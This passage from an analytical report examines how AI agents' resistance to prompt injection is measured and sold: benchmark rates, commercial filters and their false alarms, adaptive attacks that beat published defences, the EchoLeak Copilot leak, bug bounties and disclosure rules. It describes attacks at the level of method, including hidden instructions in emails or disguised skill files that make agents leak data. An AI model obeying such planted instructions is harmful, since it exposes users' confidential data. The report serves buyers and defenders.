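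The choice of attacker can even reverse the order of models from the same company. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives failure rates for GPT-5.6 of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94%, with the caution that these aren't the odds of a real breach. The highest rate is for Sol, the most capable version, and the other two are presumably for Terra and Luna. If so, Sol was the easiest of the three for OpenAI's attacker to hijack. It was the hardest to hijack with Gray Swan's attacks, whose success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

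Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun these tests, because the company does not share GPT-Red. It has a good reason, since a model trained to hijack agents would help criminals as well as testers. Without it, though, buyers can't verify OpenAI's figure or find out how a competing agent would fare against the same attacker.

### Gray Swan and its customers

Gray Swan gets its attacks from public contests with prize money. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Contestants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model. The developers of the models helped design the contest. The paper on its results (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and British and American government institutes that test AI.

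The benchmark in the Opus 5 card grew out of this contest. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Anthropic says it selected because they worked on several models. Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model tested, 2.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have included some, so any resulting bias would favor the competitors. Anthropic also warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because contestants had developed some of the attacks against that model. There are about 40 attacks per scenario, so the set is less varied than the total of 1,130 suggests.

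OpenAI's September card comes closest to a common scale with Anthropic's, using attacks from the same company and the same limit of 15 attempts. OpenAI reports a rate of 8.5% for Astra, and Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5. This fourfold difference is not a reliable measure of relative robustness, because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, which included newer ones from an April contest. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both cards, has a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. If every model's rate rose in the same proportion on the larger set, Opus 5's would be about 2.7%, but there is no particular reason to expect that, since attacks often work on one model and fail on another. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on.

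Gray Swan now publishes results itself in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had reports on 78 models by early December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks covers indirect prompt injection. The company runs each new release through its tests and publishes the results. This solves one problem with system cards, because the developer no longer decides which results appear. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents buyers from inspecting the attacks or judging whether they resemble anything their own agents will face.

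The tracker needs its independence policy because the companies that Gray Swan ranks are also its customers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan tests models before release for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and runs private contests for developers. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the developer Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its autumn injection contest. On 2 December the tracker added an injection result for an entry that carries Gray Swan's own name, "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)".

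None of this shows that the rankings are wrong. If a tester went easy on its customers, everyone would soon score near zero on its benchmark, and developers would have little use for it. But a company that depends on a few large developers for its business is less free to publish results that embarrass them.

### PromptArmor's ranking

PromptArmor sells to companies that vet the AI products they buy, and its researchers look for attacks on commercial agents. Days after Anthropic launched its office agent Cowork, they showed that a file disguised as a harmless "skill" document could make the agent send a user's confidential files to an attacker, according to VentureBeat.

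PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is a benchmark of attacks of this kind. It uses tasks from GDPval, an existing collection of professional work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor planted injections in the task material, basing them on attacks its researchers have found in real products. The attacker's aims include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor ran each test case five times on each of 22 models, all at medium reasoning effort. The table shows some of its results beside those in the two system cards.

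| Model | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic's card) | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks (OpenAI's card) | PromptArmor (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | | | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | | 4.3% (±2.9) |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Grok 4.5 | | | 91.4% (±4.0) |

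PromptArmor ranks Astra slightly ahead of Opus 5. Comparing the Gray Swan results directly would put Opus 5 well ahead of Astra, but that comparison ignores the difference between the two sets of Gray Swan attacks. The sources agree that GPT-5.6 Sol is much easier to hijack than either model. This agreement is stronger evidence than one ranking alone because the two testers have opposite commercial interests. Gray Swan has reasons to keep developers happy, while PromptArmor gains when AI products look dangerous and advertises the benchmark as the only one known to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon.

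The order at the top of PromptArmor's list depends on very few test cases. All 22 of its published rates equal a whole number divided by 210, which implies 42 test cases at five runs each. If so, attacks succeeded in 5 runs against Gemini 4 Carbon, 9 against Argon, 16 against Astra and 21 against Fable 5.2. Astra's five-run lead over Fable 5.2 could come from a single test case.

PromptArmor's margins of error are about what 210 independent runs would give, so they appear not to account for repeated runs of the same case. If the runs were independent, Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2 would be unlikely to be due to chance. But if all five runs of a case nearly always had the same result, the comparison would be roughly one failed case to four or five, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A buyer can rely on the large differences, such as the one between Grok 4.5 and its successor Grok 4.7,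 at 33.3%, but this evidence is too weak for choosing between the top five models.

The rankings are also a poor guide to how often an agent will fail in use, because measured failure rates depend on how strong the tester's attacks are. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), a study for Alice, a company that works with developers on model safety, tested eight models as office agents. Every leading model tested failed in most of the 147 scenarios, which came from seven kinds of work. The contrast with the low rates in the developers' cards suggests that absolute rates from different testers depend on the attacks as much as on the agents.

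### How benchmarks go out of date

In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its latest models had "saturated" the commonly used tests of robustness, meaning their scores are too close to perfect for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests from its September card for this reason. By then, Anthropic had stopped using an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

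A benchmark becomes less useful over time partly because testers build it from attacks that work on current models, and developers then train the next models to resist similar attacks. Early in its development, GPT-Red found a type of attack in which the injected text imitates the target model's own reasoning. It worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. This is a real improvement, but attackers will have switched to other methods.

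Even a saturated test can show that a model has got worse, so retiring one has a drawback too. One of the two tests that OpenAI dropped covered connectors, which link an agent to services such as email. VentureBeat pointed out that the connector score had fallen from 0.998 to 0.963 in the April card for GPT-5.5. This means failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, which OpenAI didn't describe as a regression. Customers who rely on connectors can no longer look up whether the score has fallen again.

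Replacing the attacks regularly, as Gray Swan does, keeps a test difficult but makes it hard to track a product's robustness over time. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack rates of 20.0% and 27.0% would look like a decline in robustness if they belonged to two successive models. Models also change quickly. Astra's card came out on 3 September, and by 17 November Gray Swan had published a report on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

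### The case for publishing imperfect figures

A developer that publishes detailed results takes a commercial risk. Anthropic published the highest injection rates of any leading developer in spring 2026, and VentureBeat ran a chart headed "Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged". Google had published no rate for Gemini 3 and faced no such chart. A hurried buyer could conclude that Anthropic's agent was the more dangerous of the two. A seller could therefore lose sales because buyers can see its product's faults but not its competitors', whereas good sellers in Akerlof's market lose because buyers can't see quality.

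VentureBeat nevertheless argued, persuasively, that the 31.5% was the most solid evidence in its comparison, because Anthropic published it with the number of attempts, a description of the attacker and a second rate of 0.5% with safeguards on. Customers can use these details to work out what to ask, and the most valuable question may be which of the two rates applies. The 0.5% was for Anthropic's own browser products, and a company that builds an agent on the same model through Anthropic's programming interface gets the model without those safeguards. Customers would not have known to ask about this if Anthropic had published only a general assurance or only the lower rate.

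The figures are also more reliable for comparing one developer's results with each other than for comparing companies. When a developer runs the same attacks on an old and a new model, most of the problems with attempt counts and attack sets disappear. The attack rate in a browser fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5, which is good evidence that a customer still using the older model for browsing should upgrade. A customer can also compare results within one card to see which uses are riskiest and avoid using the agent for them. The developer still decides which results to publish, so weaknesses it didn't test for or left out won't appear.

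Publication may also push other sellers to disclose more. In February VentureBeat criticized OpenAI for not showing how its failure rates changed over repeated attempts, which Anthropic's card did. By September OpenAI was reporting Gray Swan's results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. OpenAI may have had other reasons for adding them, and two companies are too few to establish a trend, but buyers can now see how its models' failure rates change over repeated attempts, which they couldn't in the spring.

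VentureBeat advised buyers to set a pass mark and run their own injection tests before deploying an agent, because a developer's test doesn't include the customer's own prompts, permissions and data. This is sensible advice for a bank but hard for a small firm to follow. To be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of a given kind of attack will succeed, a buyer needs to run about 300 independent attempts and see them all fail, since the upper limit on the success rate is then roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. The buyer would also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer replaced the model.

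## Filters sold to detect prompt injection

A company that doubts its agent's resistance to prompt injection can buy a filter from another seller. The filter reads each email, web page or other tool result before the agent does. It is usually a small language model that scores each text and flags any whose score passes a threshold. The surrounding software then discards the flagged text, or stops the task and asks a person what to do. Filters need no change to the agent, so they are the easiest defence to install.

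The market for these filters is young. In August 2024, Palit and Woods searched for such tools and found nine commercial products, all launched in the previous two years, and four open-source ones (*Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, 2025). Large security companies have since entered the market. CrowdStrike made its own product generally available in December 2025 (CrowdStrike, 2025), and Check Point now sells a filter from Lakera, an early specialist, under the Check Point name (Check Point, 2026).

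### The tests behind the advertised rates

CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian* page advertises "99% detection efficacy of prompt attacks". A footnote attributes the figure to "internal benchmark testing". CrowdStrike doesn't say there how many attacks it used, who wrote them or how often the product flags harmless text.

Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* reports a "PINT score" of 97.7% and a false positive rate of 0.16%. PINT is Lakera's own benchmark of 3,007 English inputs. It mixes attacks with ordinary documents, chat messages and harmless text that resembles an attack, so the score doesn't measure the share of attacks the filter catches. Anyone can use the code, but Lakera keeps the inputs private so that nobody can train on them. In Lakera's own table of results, its filter came first in June 2024 with 98.1%, ahead of Amazon's with 92.8% and Meta's with 90.4%. Lakera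 promises never to train its filter directly on the test inputs, but some of them come from its proprietary collection of attacks, and it also builds the filter from proprietary collections.

Meta gives away its filter, Prompt Guard 2. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article on Meta's security tools, the filter caught 97.5% of attacks when Meta set it to flag 1% of harmless inputs. This claim is more informative than CrowdStrike's because Meta reports both rates at the same setting. But Meta measured them on a private dataset, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

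Palit and Woods ran one of the few independent tests of commercial filters, using 500 prompts that mostly imitated hostile users. When Lakera's filter was given the prompts alone, it caught 50% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless prompts. When it was also given the instructions of the application under attack, it caught 71% and wrongly flagged 14%. These results show that a filter's score on one collection of attacks is a poor guide to its score on another. They don't refute the 97.7% figure, because Palit and Woods tested an earlier version of the product and the two tests measure different things.

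The same study shows how a single score can mislead even when the tester is independent. About 76% of the 500 prompts were attacks, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have been about 76% accurate. None of the seven security tools reached that accuracy, although several were far more useful than such a filter.

### One hostile document in 10,000

Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, and that one document in 10,000 is hostile. In a million documents, the filter catches 99 of the 100 hostile ones but also flags 9,999 clean ones. The customer gets about 100 false alarms for every attack caught, even though the advertised 99% is accurate. If checking an alert takes five minutes, finding one attack takes more than eight hours on average.

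Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more than improving detection, because a filter that caught all 100 attacks would still raise 9,999 false alarms. At the 0.16% false alarm rate Lakera advertises, a filter that caught 99% of attacks would raise about 16 false alarms for each attack it caught. Reducing that to one would require a filter that wrongly flags only about one clean document in 10,000.

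Agents read many documents per task. If an agent reads 20 clean documents and the filter has a 1% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others, the filter interrupts about 18% of harmless tasks. In practice, false alarms cluster on certain kinds of material. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that filters often mistook requests to review code for attacks.

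Customers respond by raising the filter's threshold so that it flags less. *PromptShield* (2025), a paper on detection at low false alarm rates, considers a setting at which an existing filter caught 22.8% of attacks and blocked 3% of harmless use, and doubts that any provider would be enthusiastic about deploying the filter at that setting. Lakera advises its customers to run harmless data through the product and compare what it flags at different sensitivity levels. This is good advice, but a customer who follows it may end up with a setting that catches far fewer attacks than the advertised one.

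A filter may catch far fewer injections when its threshold is set to reduce false alarms. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested an open-source filter called PIGuard on simulated tool results. At its default threshold, it caught about three quarters of the injections but flagged a fifth of the clean results. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean results, it caught 2% of the injections. A buyer therefore needs to know the threshold behind any detection rate. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, a paper from a company that makes a competing filter, complain that published evaluations often omit the threshold or use a different one for each dataset.

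Customers also see every false alarm but may never notice a missed attack. A seller that wants to keep its customers therefore gains more by reducing false alarms than by catching more attacks, and it can reduce false alarms by letting more attacks through without drawing complaints.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its developer's rules). The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. For one method of training models to ignore injections, it rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

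Four of the 12 defenses were filters. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against products from Protect AI, Meta and Google, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Combining several filters did not stop it. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

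These percentages come from attacks made under favourable conditions, so they don't mean that nine in ten injections on the open web would get past a filter. The team used large amounts of computing power because it was testing whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort that took. Its attack program also received the score that the filter gave each attempt. An outsider attacking a company's email agent usually wouldn't have those scores without a copy of the same filter. Nasr and colleagues still call filters "useful—but limited", since they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

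The developers had mostly measured their defences' near-zero attack success rates on fixed test sets or with generic automated attacks. The team that tested the defences included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind researchers reported a result that went against their employer's commercial interest, since Google sells one of the filters that failed.

### Tests since then

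Later research has found that results on one fixed test set don't even predict results on another. Liu tested 15 downloadable filters on three public benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate the records and messages an agent's tools return, while BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. The table shows the share of injections five of the filters caught when Liu set each one to flag 1% of clean inputs.

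| Filter | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The filter that did best on BIPIA was among the worst on AgentDojo. Across all 15 filters Liu tested, the rankings on these two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.01, so a filter's rank on one did not help predict its rank on the other. Meta's filter caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's private dataset, but between 10% and 69% in Liu's tests at the same false alarm rate.

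PIGuard's training data explains its high score. Its developers trained it on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. These included none of the attacks in Liu's main test, but those attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of text. Having seen an attack before didn't help PIGuard when the surrounding text was new. It had trained on most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts, and it caught 52% of these and 56% of the rest. A seller's promise that it didn't train on the test inputs, such as Lakera's about PINT, therefore gives buyers less assurance if the training and test material come from the same source.

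Probes, which detect injections from a model's internal activity instead of its text, can score between 0.93 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that simple statistics about the conversation, mainly how far along it was, scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the same kind of test. A probe could therefore score well by learning when injections tend to arrive, without recognizing any.

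In Liu's tests, the Horizon-Labs filter, which its developers trained on agent-style material, scored highest on both agent benchmarks and raised almost no false alarms on them. But it missed most of the BIPIA attacks. The attacks were all fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to a filter would do better. The study leaves out commercial filters that run only on the seller's servers, so CrowdStrike's 99% figure remains untested.

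False alarm rates were more predictable than detection rates. They ranged from zero to more than 90% at the default settings, but filters that flagged many clean results on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other. A buyer can measure the false alarm rate from its own agent's records without writing any attacks. Buyers therefore depend on the seller most for the detection rate, which is the less reliable of the two figures.

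Testers can also overstate a product's vulnerability. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports scoring the same test runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's target tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when the agent also had to use the tool as the attacker intended. A critic who wanted to discredit a product could get a bad result from careless scoring alone.

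### The critics and the sellers' reply

Sander Schulhoff, who runs prompt injection contests and co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, argues that filters don't work and make their buyers overconfident. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is somewhat speculative. The seller runs an automated attack on the customer's model. The attack finds dangerous behaviour, as it would with any model, and the alarmed customer buys the seller's filter. But this attack doesn't test the filter. A customer could ask the seller to repeat it with the filter on, and Schulhoff predicts that the filter would fail.

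One of Schulhoff's arguments is that the number of possible prompts is so vast that a filter which stops 99% of them still leaves more than anyone could test. This is true, but a customer's risk depends on how hard it is to find a prompt that gets past the filter and works. He replies that filters didn't discourage the people in his contests, but they had come to break a particular system, and a criminal may move on to an easier target. Schulhoff also has something to sell, and his post ends by advertising private testing, security advice and his courses on attacking AI systems.

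*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), a survey of 100 agents published by the company Adversa, found that 83% of the agents' claimed defences rest on no public evidence. Published research, code open to inspection and documented compliance all counted as evidence. The figure covers every kind of defence, including limits on what an agent can access, so it is not a failure rate for filters. A defence without public evidence may still work, and the survey's scores apparently include credit for many such defences. The survey also promotes Adversa's own scoring system as a basis for purchasing decisions.

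Gray Swan, whose attacks appear in several developers' system cards, is another critic with products to sell. Its *7 Deadly Signs of AI Security Snake Oil* (2026) mocks sellers who rely on static benchmarks and lists of the attack categories they cover, then recommends Gray Swan's own attack program and defences. The critics' interests don't make them wrong, and the published tests support much of what they say about static benchmarks. But much of the advice on what buyers should do instead of relying on sellers' figures comes from people selling an alternative.

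Sellers answer that a filter is only one layer of protection. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* recommends combining content checks with limits on automated traffic to create "layered defenses", and Check Point adds checks on user behaviour to Lakera's filter. This answer is reasonable if the layers fail for different reasons. Two filters that look for the same features will tend to miss the same attacks. If each also wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, and they rarely flag the same ones, the customer gets nearly twice as many false alarms as with one filter.

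A hard limit outside the model, of the kind David C recommends, may be a better second layer because it doesn't need to recognize the attack. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty and colleagues (2026) found results consistent with such limits being harder for an adaptive attacker to beat than filters, but they caution that the results don't establish this. The layers argument is also hard to reconcile with a headline figure of 99%, from which a hurried buyer may conclude that one layer is nearly enough.

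### The older security market

Buyers of conventional security products had the same complaints before anyone sold filters for AI agents. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) draws on interviews with more than 100 people, about half of them heads of security at large organizations and the rest mainly sellers, testers, regulators and executives. Ninety percent thought security technology was less effective than it needed to be. None could point to a common definition of effectiveness, and one head of security described buying a product and then having to "hope the technology will work".

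The report blames information asymmetry and cites Akerlof. Its evidence for that explanation is weaker than its evidence of dissatisfaction, because the interviewer suggested the explanation and participants agreed with it. The interviews also give some support to Grigg's view that sellers may not know the quality of their own products. Participants generally thought that security companies' leaders believed in what they sold, but a couple of heads of security had seen shortcuts and exaggerated claims arise at lower levels, where the leaders might not notice them.

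About two thirds of participants wanted independent, public testing. To show why it is needed, the report gives the example of an attacker who might spend $500,000 looking for a flaw in one product, because the flaw can then be used against every customer. Each customer might spend $10,000 on testing the product, so 50 of them would have to pool their budgets to match the attacker. But few customers want to pay for a test when they can ask their peers for free. Testing companies therefore work with small budgets and mostly rely on questionnaires that the sellers fill in. They can also end up in open disputes with sellers, as NSS Labs did with CrowdStrike in 2017.

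Warranties had not solved the problem either. Some sellers offered guarantees backed by insurance, but Debate Security found that these were too easy to get because insurers relied on the sellers' marketing material. A weak product could carry the same guarantee as a strong one, so buyers could not use guarantees to judge quality.

Like other security products, AI filters are hard to test when their makers don't want to take part. Palit and Woods could test all four of the open-source tools they had found but only three of the nine commercial ones, and only four of the nine sellers offered free trials. Buyers could treat a refusal as a warning if nearly every seller took part, but with two thirds of the commercial products missing, they can infer little about any one product from its seller's refusal. Palit and Woods concluded that testing the whole market would take a bigger budget or a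 partner with the standing to bring sellers together, and suggested MITRE, which already evaluates other security products.

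## The EchoLeak vulnerability and the duty to report security flaws

Buyers who can't test a product can still learn from its failures if somebody reports them. For conventional software, a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each listed flaw a number and a short record. In June 2025 Microsoft added an entry for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and the company's other office programs.

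### Five months from report to repair

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that researchers at Aim Security, an AI security startup, spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. In January 2025 they found that an outsider could make it leak a company's data by emailing hidden instructions to an employee. The attack, EchoLeak, didn't require the employee to click on anything, and Aim called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

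Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished in June. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, thought five months was a very long time to fix a flaw like this. He blamed the delay partly on the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Aim published nothing until the fix was complete.

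Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organizations exposed until shortly before then. An attacker could potentially have reached chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations. Microsoft knew about the flaw for those five months and its customers didn't, which is the situation in Akerlof's model. Before January, apparently neither side knew, which Grigg considers normal in security. Microsoft learned of the flaw because an outside firm had spent months looking.

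### What Microsoft published

Microsoft and Aim both went public on 11 June 2025. Microsoft told customers in its advisory that it had fully dealt with the issue and that they didn't need to do anything. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence, as an "Ai command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. The field for the affected version contains only a dash. The record doesn't give the date when customers became exposed or the date of the fix, but it shows that Microsoft reserved the catalogue number on 9 April, two months before customers heard of the problem.

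Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, which counts as critical. Analysts at the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it lower, at 7.5, because they did not share Microsoft's judgments that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

Customers could check very little of this because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. When software runs on a customer's own computers, the customer can see which version is installed, and a specialist can compare a fixed version with the old one. A Copilot customer could at most try Aim's attack and see it fail, which would not show whether Microsoft had removed the weakness or only blocked that particular attack.

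Microsoft also said that it fixed the flaw before any customers were affected. Gruss knew of no evidence that anyone had been targeted, and three days after publication the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. This is somewhat reassuring, but Microsoft was much better placed than anyone else to look for attacks. Any victims might not have noticed, because the attack made Copilot hide where its instructions came from.

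Customers would once not have received even this one-sentence record. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that, until 2024, cloud companies said nothing about flaws they had fixed unless customers had to act. Microsoft then promised to publish entries for all critical flaws in its cloud services. It has published at least some since, and VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* lists three more for Copilot, none of which required customer action. Outsiders can't tell how many critical flaws Microsoft has fixed but not published.

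### Why prompt injection fits the catalogue badly

The CVE catalogue is most useful for software that customers install. A company's security team runs a scanner that compares installed versions with the catalogue, then updates whatever is out of date. Customers of a hosted agent have no installed version to compare and no update to apply. An entry can still help a buyer judge the seller's record, but a seller that publishes entries may look worse than one that publishes none, as Anthropic did when it published its attack rates.

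The seller also usually gets to decide first whether a flaw deserves a CVE entry. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first opportunity to make that decision to the organization with the most appropriate scope, which is often the product's supplier. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme must decide. If the flaw isn't public and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder must use a dispute procedure. It is therefore easier for a researcher to get an entry after publishing a flaw than while waiting for a fix.

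The rules don't let suppliers refuse an entry merely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. They recommend an entry if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier needs to act on it or assess the risk. But they advise against treating a way around "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This exception is reasonable for spam filters and virus scanners, which everybody knows will miss things, but it also covers most of the defenses sellers offer against prompt injection. By Rehberger's account, Anthropic described auto mode as a best-effort classifier, not a guarantee. A seller that describes its safeguard this way has a good argument that bypassing it doesn't merit an entry, even if the seller advertises a 99% detection rate.

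It is also unclear which product should get the entry when the weakness lies in the model, since many companies may build agents on the same one. Under the rules, if developers had a secure way to use the underlying component, each product that used it insecurely gets its own entry. If there was no secure way, a single entry covers them all. For an agent, secure use of the model might mean limiting what the agent could reach. A single entry for prompt injection would give buyers no information about any particular agent. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws should receive entries. The group that wrote it thinks most of the problems arise in applications rather than models, which favours separate entries.

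The catalogue's labels make it hard to count its prompt injection entries. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows 29 records under the prompt injection class as of November 2026. The whole catalogue gained 48,171 entries in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a general class for injection flaws, so it isn't among the 29.

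### Bounties paid without an entry

Many companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Grigg favoured these payments, but the seller might not share what it learns from them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the security researcher Aonan Guan found flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and discuss code. Each agent read text that strangers could post, and Guan used such text to make it reveal secret keys. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. GitHub first dismissed its flaw as a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, but eventually paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount. Anthropic added to the security notes in its documentation, but none of the companies published an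 advisory or a CVE entry.

The flaw in Anthropic's tool had a slightly higher severity score than EchoLeak, although different companies did the scoring. Customers also had more need to know about it, because these tools run inside their own development process and some customers stay on an older version until they choose to change it. Their scanners won't warn them about a flaw that has no entry in the catalogue. Microsoft published an entry for EchoLeak, which customers could do nothing about, but its subsidiary published none for a flaw that some customers could have fixed by updating.

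The companies may have had defensible reasons for staying silent. The usual countermeasures are only partial, so an advisory might have alerted attackers to a method that still sometimes worked. The Next Web also points out that there is no established procedure for disclosing flaws in agents. But Guan published his findings, and after that the companies' silence mostly kept the information from customers who don't follow security news.

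The rules of August 2026 may help a little. A supplier must now offer a way to request an entry without accepting terms that restrict publication, or it loses its right to decide first. This matters because many bounty programmes require researchers to keep their findings confidential.

Buyers could in principle also learn something about a product's quality from a bounty. If a seller offered $100,000 to anyone who could make its agent leak a planted document, and nobody collected in a year, buyers would have some reason to think the agent was hard to hijack. A seller whose agent was easy to hijack couldn't afford the same offer. Buyers would learn almost nothing from an unclaimed $100 reward, since few skilled people would spend weeks trying to earn it.

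### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, has made some reporting compulsory since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects their product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, they must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for an incident. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reported that fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

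These reports go to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale, though it may delay this in exceptional circumstances. The public doesn't see the reports. The regulation separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users and, where necessary, to tell them what they can do, but it gives prospective buyers no equivalent right.

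EchoLeak would probably not have triggered the duty to report, even if the Act had applied in 2025. The law firm Freshfields explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence of malicious use, and nobody found any for EchoLeak. A seller can therefore know of a critical flaw for five months without having to report it, as long as no attacker is known to have used it.

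The duty also depends on what the seller knows. A customer complaint or news story can start the reporting period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, and the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. But manufacturers don't have to search their older products for problems. A seller that keeps few records of what its agents do will find fewer attacks and have fewer to report, so the law gives sellers a slight incentive not to look for them.

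The Act covers only some hosted agents. It applies to a product and any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and the product needs to work. If customers install a coding agent that sends its work to the seller's servers, the Act should therefore cover both the agent and that remote processing. It probably doesn't cover an agent that customers reach only through a website, because the servers aren't supporting a separate product. Copilot is harder to classify, since people use it both inside installed programs and on the web. A separate EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, requires cloud companies to report significant incidents, but an unexploited flaw doesn't count as an incident.

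The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and publish information about the flaws they fix. The publication rule could help buyers more than the current duties, because it applies even if no one has exploited the flaw. It would cover a flaw like EchoLeak if the agent counts as a product. The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities will be hard to apply to agents. Read strictly, it could rule out every agent that reads strangers' text, since the general weakness to prompt injection is well known. If regulators count only specific, documented attacks, a seller could comply by blocking those without fixing the underlying weakness. The Act leaves compensation for harm to liability law and contracts.

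### The record of disclosure in older markets

The reporting duties are less than three months old, so the best evidence on whether disclosure works comes from cases where flaws in ordinary software or thefts of personal data were disclosed.

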